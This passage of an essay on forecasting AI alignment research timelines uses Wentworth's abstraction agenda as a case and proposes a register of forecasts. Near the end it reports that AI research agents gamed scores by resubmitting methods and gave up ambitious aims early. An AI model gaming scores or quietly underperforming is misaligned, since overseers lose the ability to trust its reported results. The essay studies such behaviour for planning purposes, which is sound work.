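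By then he had broadened his goal. He still wanted AI to learn human values in the long run, but he now planned to find out which goals an AI's own concepts could naturally express. One candidate was corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He said this didn't change his daily work, because he needed to understand abstraction either way.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* presents its plan as a "median happy trajectory", one path among many. The first step is to understand abstraction well enough to interpret AI systems reliably, and the next is to point an AI's own planning machinery at a suitable goal. Wentworth wrote that he wasn't really trying to make this particular plan happen, and was working on problems that would block many plans. In the medium term, he hoped for a "grand theorem" connecting the concepts inside a trained system with structures in the world around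 it.

Wentworth was less hopeful by the end of 2024. He and his collaborator David Lorell had spent three to four months on an image editor meant to test the theory, and they considered the project a major mistake because it taught them so little. Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on shared questions and methods, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they would need to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track.

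Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* gives no new completion date or probability. It describes one main mathematical advance, which characterises the information that many separate parts of a system share. Wentworth says the main task is now to find the next advance, and he calls that work "wide open, very exploratory".

### What the updates can settle

Several of Wentworth's forecasts have dates, although few have a clear test of success:

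| Forecast | Due | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions | Mid-2022 | Not delivered by December 2022 |
| Core theory, in about three years | Late 2024 | Still looking for the next main piece at the end of 2025 |
| A field with shared questions and tools, in about five years | Late 2026 | He had largely given up hope by the end of 2024 |
| The whole plan, in about eight years | Late 2029 | Not yet due |
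| Better than even odds of success before AGI | When AGI arrives | Unresolved |

The algorithms were due after six or seven months and had not arrived after almost twelve, so their overrun ratio would be at least about 1.7. The theory was expected to take three years and was still unfinished after four, at the end of 2025, which gives a ratio of at least 1.3. The first ratio is less reliable because Wentworth called the algorithms something he expected or hoped for, which made the date partly a target, and because he then gave much of his time to other things. The second is less reliable because he expected theory and practice to overlap, so the three years never had a definite end.

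The productivity estimate implies a much longer delay. If Wentworth and Lorell needed to work three to four times as fast to finish in the about five years left of the original eight, the remaining work would take 15 to 20 years at their existing pace. Adding the three years already spent gives a total of 18 to 23 years, or 2.3 to 2.9 times the original eight.

However, "on track" may have meant in time for AGI rather than within eight years. A commenter on the 2025 update thought the estimate assumed AGI was about ten years away, and doubted the pair were making much progress relative to it. On that reading, the remaining work would take 30 to 40 years. Wentworth thought a further gain of three to four times was plausible, so neither calculation is his forecast of when he'll finish.

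The record also shows that a researcher's first-year judgment of being on schedule may be unreliable. Wentworth judged his progress "in line" in 2022, but by 2024 he needed to work several times faster. The work may have become harder, or he may have misjudged it from the start. We would need many such judgments to know how well they predict later progress.

The public odds are even harder to score. If the plan fails, Wentworth could still have been right to give it a 55% chance, since such events fail to happen 45% of the time. His record can help test a forecast only when combined with many other cases.

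### Two numbers and a deadline

Wentworth's public forecast combined two corrections. It allowed for the work taking longer than eight years and for it not succeeding at all. Separating them takes only a small change to the earlier formula. As before, p is the chance of ever succeeding and F(t) is the share of successes that come by year t, this time according to the researcher's own forecast. If successful agendas take k times as long as forecast, then:

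P(success by year t) = p × G(t), where G(t) = F(t/k)

G is the corrected timing, and a correction factor of 1.5 is a value for k.

Suppose a researcher's median estimate is eight years, and the result is useful only if it comes within twelve. Assume also that timing is exponential, as it roughly was for the mathematical conjectures. Stretching the median to twelve years puts half of the successes before the deadline, so if p is 40%, the chance of success in time is 20%. Changing one number at a time gives:

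| Case | p | Median if successful | Chance by year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrun ratio of 1.5 | 40% | 12 years | 20% |
| No overrun | 40% | 8 years | 26% |
| Overrun ratio of 1.5, p doubled | 80% | 12 years | 40% |
| Overrun ratio of 4 | 40% | 32 years | 9% |

Removing the overrun adds only six percentage points, while doubling p adds 20. This suggests that p matters more than whether planners add a third or a half to their estimates. However, Kahneman's textbook had an overrun ratio of 4 (last row), and if research agendas commonly overran by that much, k would matter a great deal too.

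The comparison also depends on the exponential timing, which allows some successes to come very early and others very late. If successes are spread evenly, as in the earlier example, stretching the range from 4–12 years to 6–18 cuts the chance from 40% to 20%, so removing the overrun helps exactly as much as doubling p.

Which timing is more realistic depends on the work. A team with a list of defined tasks will probably finish near its estimate, so a delay could easily make it miss the deadline. A moderate delay has less effect on the chances of a team waiting for an idea, which could come next month or in 30 years.

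The formula also shows how much overrun and risk of failure Wentworth's public odds allowed for. If eight years was his median, his deadline was exactly twelve years and timing was exponential, then 65% of successes would come in time without any overrun, so even odds would require p to be at least 77%. The odds allowed for an overrun ratio of at most 1.5, which would require him to think that eventual success was certain. With the 60% completion rate that Fox remembered for textbook teams, the chance of success by the deadline would have been 39% even without an overrun.

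### When the deadline is uncertain

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a planner should calculate the chance of success for each possible deadline and average the results:

P(success in time) = p × [G(deadline) averaged over the possible deadlines]

At the end of 2024, Wentworth thought AI systems might be able to improve themselves in a general way within two to three years, but that about ten years was more likely. This example gives deadlines of three and ten years equal weight for simplicity, and keeps p at 40% and the median at twelve years. The chance of success is then 6% with the short deadline and 18% with the long one, for an average of 12%.

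Using the average deadline instead would be quicker, but it can be badly wrong. If successes are spread evenly between six and eighteen years, none come within three years and a third come within ten. The correct average is about 7%. A single deadline of six and a half years gives under 2%, because it leaves out the chance of having much longer.

AI developers can run late too. In the main example, the chance of success depends only on the deadline divided by the median research time. If the alignment agenda and AGI both take 50% longer than forecast, the median becomes twelve years and the deadline eighteen, and the chance of success stays at 26%. A planner who stretches only the alignment estimate therefore assumes that forecasts of AI capabilities are more accurate than forecasts of alignment research.

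That assumption may be reasonable, or even too favorable to alignment. OpenAI built its research intern slightly earlier than planned, by its own measurements. If AGI arrived after nine years instead of twelve, and the alignment work still overran by half, the chance would fall from 20% to 16%. A correction factor for alignment research therefore also needs a record of capability forecasts.

### Four candidate measures

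The easiest number to collect is an overrun ratio for defined tasks, such as building a dataset or repeating a published experiment. A laboratory may finish dozens of these in a year, so it could have a usable ratio fairly soon. But the ratio should apply only to that kind of work. If an eight-year agenda consists of three years of defined tasks and five years of looking for a new method, multiplying only the defined tasks by 1.5 gives nine and a half years, while multiplying the whole agenda gives twelve. The five years for finding a method are still a guess.

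Calibration tests estimates of p, the probability of success, more directly. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Suppose researchers give each of 20 agendas a 60% chance of success within ten years, and six of them succeed. The success rate is 30%, half of what the researchers predicted.

It's less clear how to correct the next forecast. Halving every stated probability would turn 90% into 45%. Another method is to divide the odds by a fixed factor. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1 and a 30% chance is 0.43 to 1, so the researchers' odds were 3.5 times too high. Dividing odds of 9 to 1 by 3.5 turns a 90% chance into 72%. Both methods fit the 20 agendas perfectly, and only the outcomes of forecasts other than 60% could show which is better.

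A funder choosing between agendas needs to know whether those with higher stated chances succeed more often, and calibration alone doesn't show this. If a laboratory gave every agenda a 30% chance and 30% succeeded, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't help the funder choose. At the chemical laboratory that Meadows and Marquis studied, the staff's probabilities were of little use for making such choices.

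Milestone slippage provides early evidence, and may be most useful for revising p, the chance that an agenda eventually succeeds. The size of the revision depends on how often successful and unsuccessful agendas reach their first milestone on time. Suppose 80% of agendas that eventually succeed reach it on time, compared with 40% of those that never succeed. If p starts at 40%, reaching the milestone on time raises it to 57%, and missing it lowers it to 18%. If both kinds of agenda are late equally often, a missed milestone is no reason to lower p. Nobody has these percentages for alignment research, so we can't tell how much the slip in Wentworth's first milestone should have lowered p.

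The abandonment rate matters most to a funder whose team might quit. If 10% of teams give up each year regardless of their prospects, the 20% chance in the main example falls to about 12%. This assumes that p describes what would happen if the team kept going. If the planner took p from a record that already counts abandoned agendas as failures, adjusting for abandonment again would make the forecast too low.

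Of these four measures, calibration comes closest to what the planner lacks. A ratio for defined tasks would improve timing estimates, and the other two could show when to revise a forecast. Planners would keep their current single multiplier only as the correction for defined tasks.

### A register of forecasts

To measure any of this, somebody would have to record forecasts before the results are known. One reader of Wentworth's 2022 update wrote that annual reflections like his had been "sorely lacking". A register could ask many teams for similar reports in a form that makes them comparable. Each entry would need:

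- The start date, the team and the goal, with a completion criterion and a named outside judge.
- The researcher's private estimate and any public version, with a note of who was going to see each one.
- The year by which the researcher thinks success is 50% likely and the year by which it is 80% likely, assuming that the agenda succeeds at all.
- The chance of success within 5, 10 and 20 years, counting failure as a possible outcome.
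- Dated milestones, and a forecast for each.
- The number of researchers, the computing power and the amount of work done by AI systems, updated every year.
- Every change of goal, and the reason if the team stops.

The register should ask for the probability that an agenda will succeed within a fixed period, because no one can confirm that it will never succeed. It should also accept entries only at the start of an agenda. If researchers could join later, those whose work was going well might be keener to join, which would inflate the success rate. A trusted third party could keep the private estimates sealed until the outcome is known, so that researchers would have less reason to give estimates that please a funder.

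The register could start from an existing catalogue of alignment research, which would reduce the risk of including only the famous agendas. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in one such catalogue, lists the agenda's approach, people and outputs, and estimates that it has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

A register would need a fairly large number of agendas to be useful. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the success rate within some fixed period if 40% of the agendas succeed:

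| Agendas with a known result | Range for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12% to 74% |
| 25 | 21% to 61% |
| 50 | 26% to 55% |
| 100 | 30% to 50% |
| 400 | 35% to 45% |

A sample of ten agendas would barely improve on a guess. Around 40 would usually be enough to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 40% one, and 100 would estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points. Going from 100 to 400 would only halve the uncertainty, so 50 to 100 seems a sensible first target.

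These figures assume that the agendas succeed or fail independently, which they probably don't. Suppose the 100 agendas fall into 20 groups of five, with one shared theory per group, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The register would then be about as informative as 45 independent agendas. Adding five more teams that work on a popular idea would help less than adding five with different ideas.

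The same register would also show how late agendas finish, but only for those that succeed. If 40 agendas succeeded and about two-thirds of their overrun ratios were within a factor of two of the typical ratio, a typical ratio of 1.5 would have a 95% range of about 1.2 to 1.9. That would be precise enough for most planning, although the ratio would rise as late successes came in.

A planner with a twelve-year deadline could use the register's twelve-year success rate without separating p from G. If the deadline changes, the planner has to separate them, because extra time helps agendas that are slow but not ones that are impossible.

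The main drawback is the wait. If 20 agendas joined each year, getting twelve-year results for 100 of them would take 16 years, longer than the deadline in the example. Two-year milestones for the same 100 would be complete after six years. Researchers could also search for old forecasts, such as Wentworth's, and score them now. They would have to include every dated forecast they found, because people are more likely to remember forecasts that turned out strikingly right or wrong.

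### Whether AI researchers change the factor

By the time a register had enough results, AI systems might be doing much of the research. Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest that this would change the correction factor much more for some kinds of work than for others. Both studies mainly used agents running Claude Opus 4.8, so the model alone is unlikely to explain the difference in their results.

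In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

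The score measured what share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the training closed. It was averaged over three to five tests so that a method had to improve on all of them. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over, so even this well-defined work depended on people choosing good tests.

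Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

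In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that has no score to improve. For each of two unpublished papers on AI, they gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the paper's central question. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall marks of two and one out of six. The agents proposed ideas close to the original authors' ideas, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with hours to spare and over half their budget for model use unspent. Measured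 by time alone, each project would have an overrun ratio slightly below 1, even though neither answered its question.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better. Still, the contrast with the ten known faults is what we'd expect if AI currently helps most where good results can be quickly separated from bad ones by a test. Chen and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

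Wentworth expects people's own understanding to remain the main limit on what they can hand over to AI, since they have to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. If he is right, there is a limit to how much faster work on defined tasks can shorten an agenda. Suppose such tasks make up 40% of an agenda with a median of twelve years, and AI does them ten times as fast. They would take about half a year instead of 4.8 years, but the other 7.2 years would remain, so the median would fall to 7.7 years. Even if AI did the defined tasks instantly, the median would still be 7.2 years.

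With p still at 40%, a median of 7.7 years raises the chance of success within twelve years from 20% to 26%. But the same AI systems could also speed up work on AI capabilities. If that brought the deadline forward from twelve years to eight, the chance would be 21%, close to the original 20%. Chen and colleagues see a related risk that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, because some serious faults may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, which would make each experiment on them slow.

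AI might also raise p, for example by trying hundreds of approaches that no human team would have time for. But easy attempts could inflate a register's success rate. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating, and in most of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. They could catch this because they had fixed tests and a record of every attempt. An open-ended agenda would depend much more on its outside judge.

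AI's effect on the overrun ratio depends on how much researchers expect it to speed up their work when they make their estimates. Suppose a task would take six years without AI. A researcher who expects AI to make it three times as fast will estimate two years. If AI only makes it twice as fast, the task takes three years and has an overrun ratio of 1.5, even though AI halved the time. Ratios could therefore rise during a period of rapid progress because researchers had expected even faster progress.

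A register should therefore record how much help each forecaster expected from AI, as well as how much they got. It should also report results by the year each agenda began. A success rate for agendas that began in 2021 would describe research that people did mostly without AI, and might be a poor guide to an agenda that begins in 2027.
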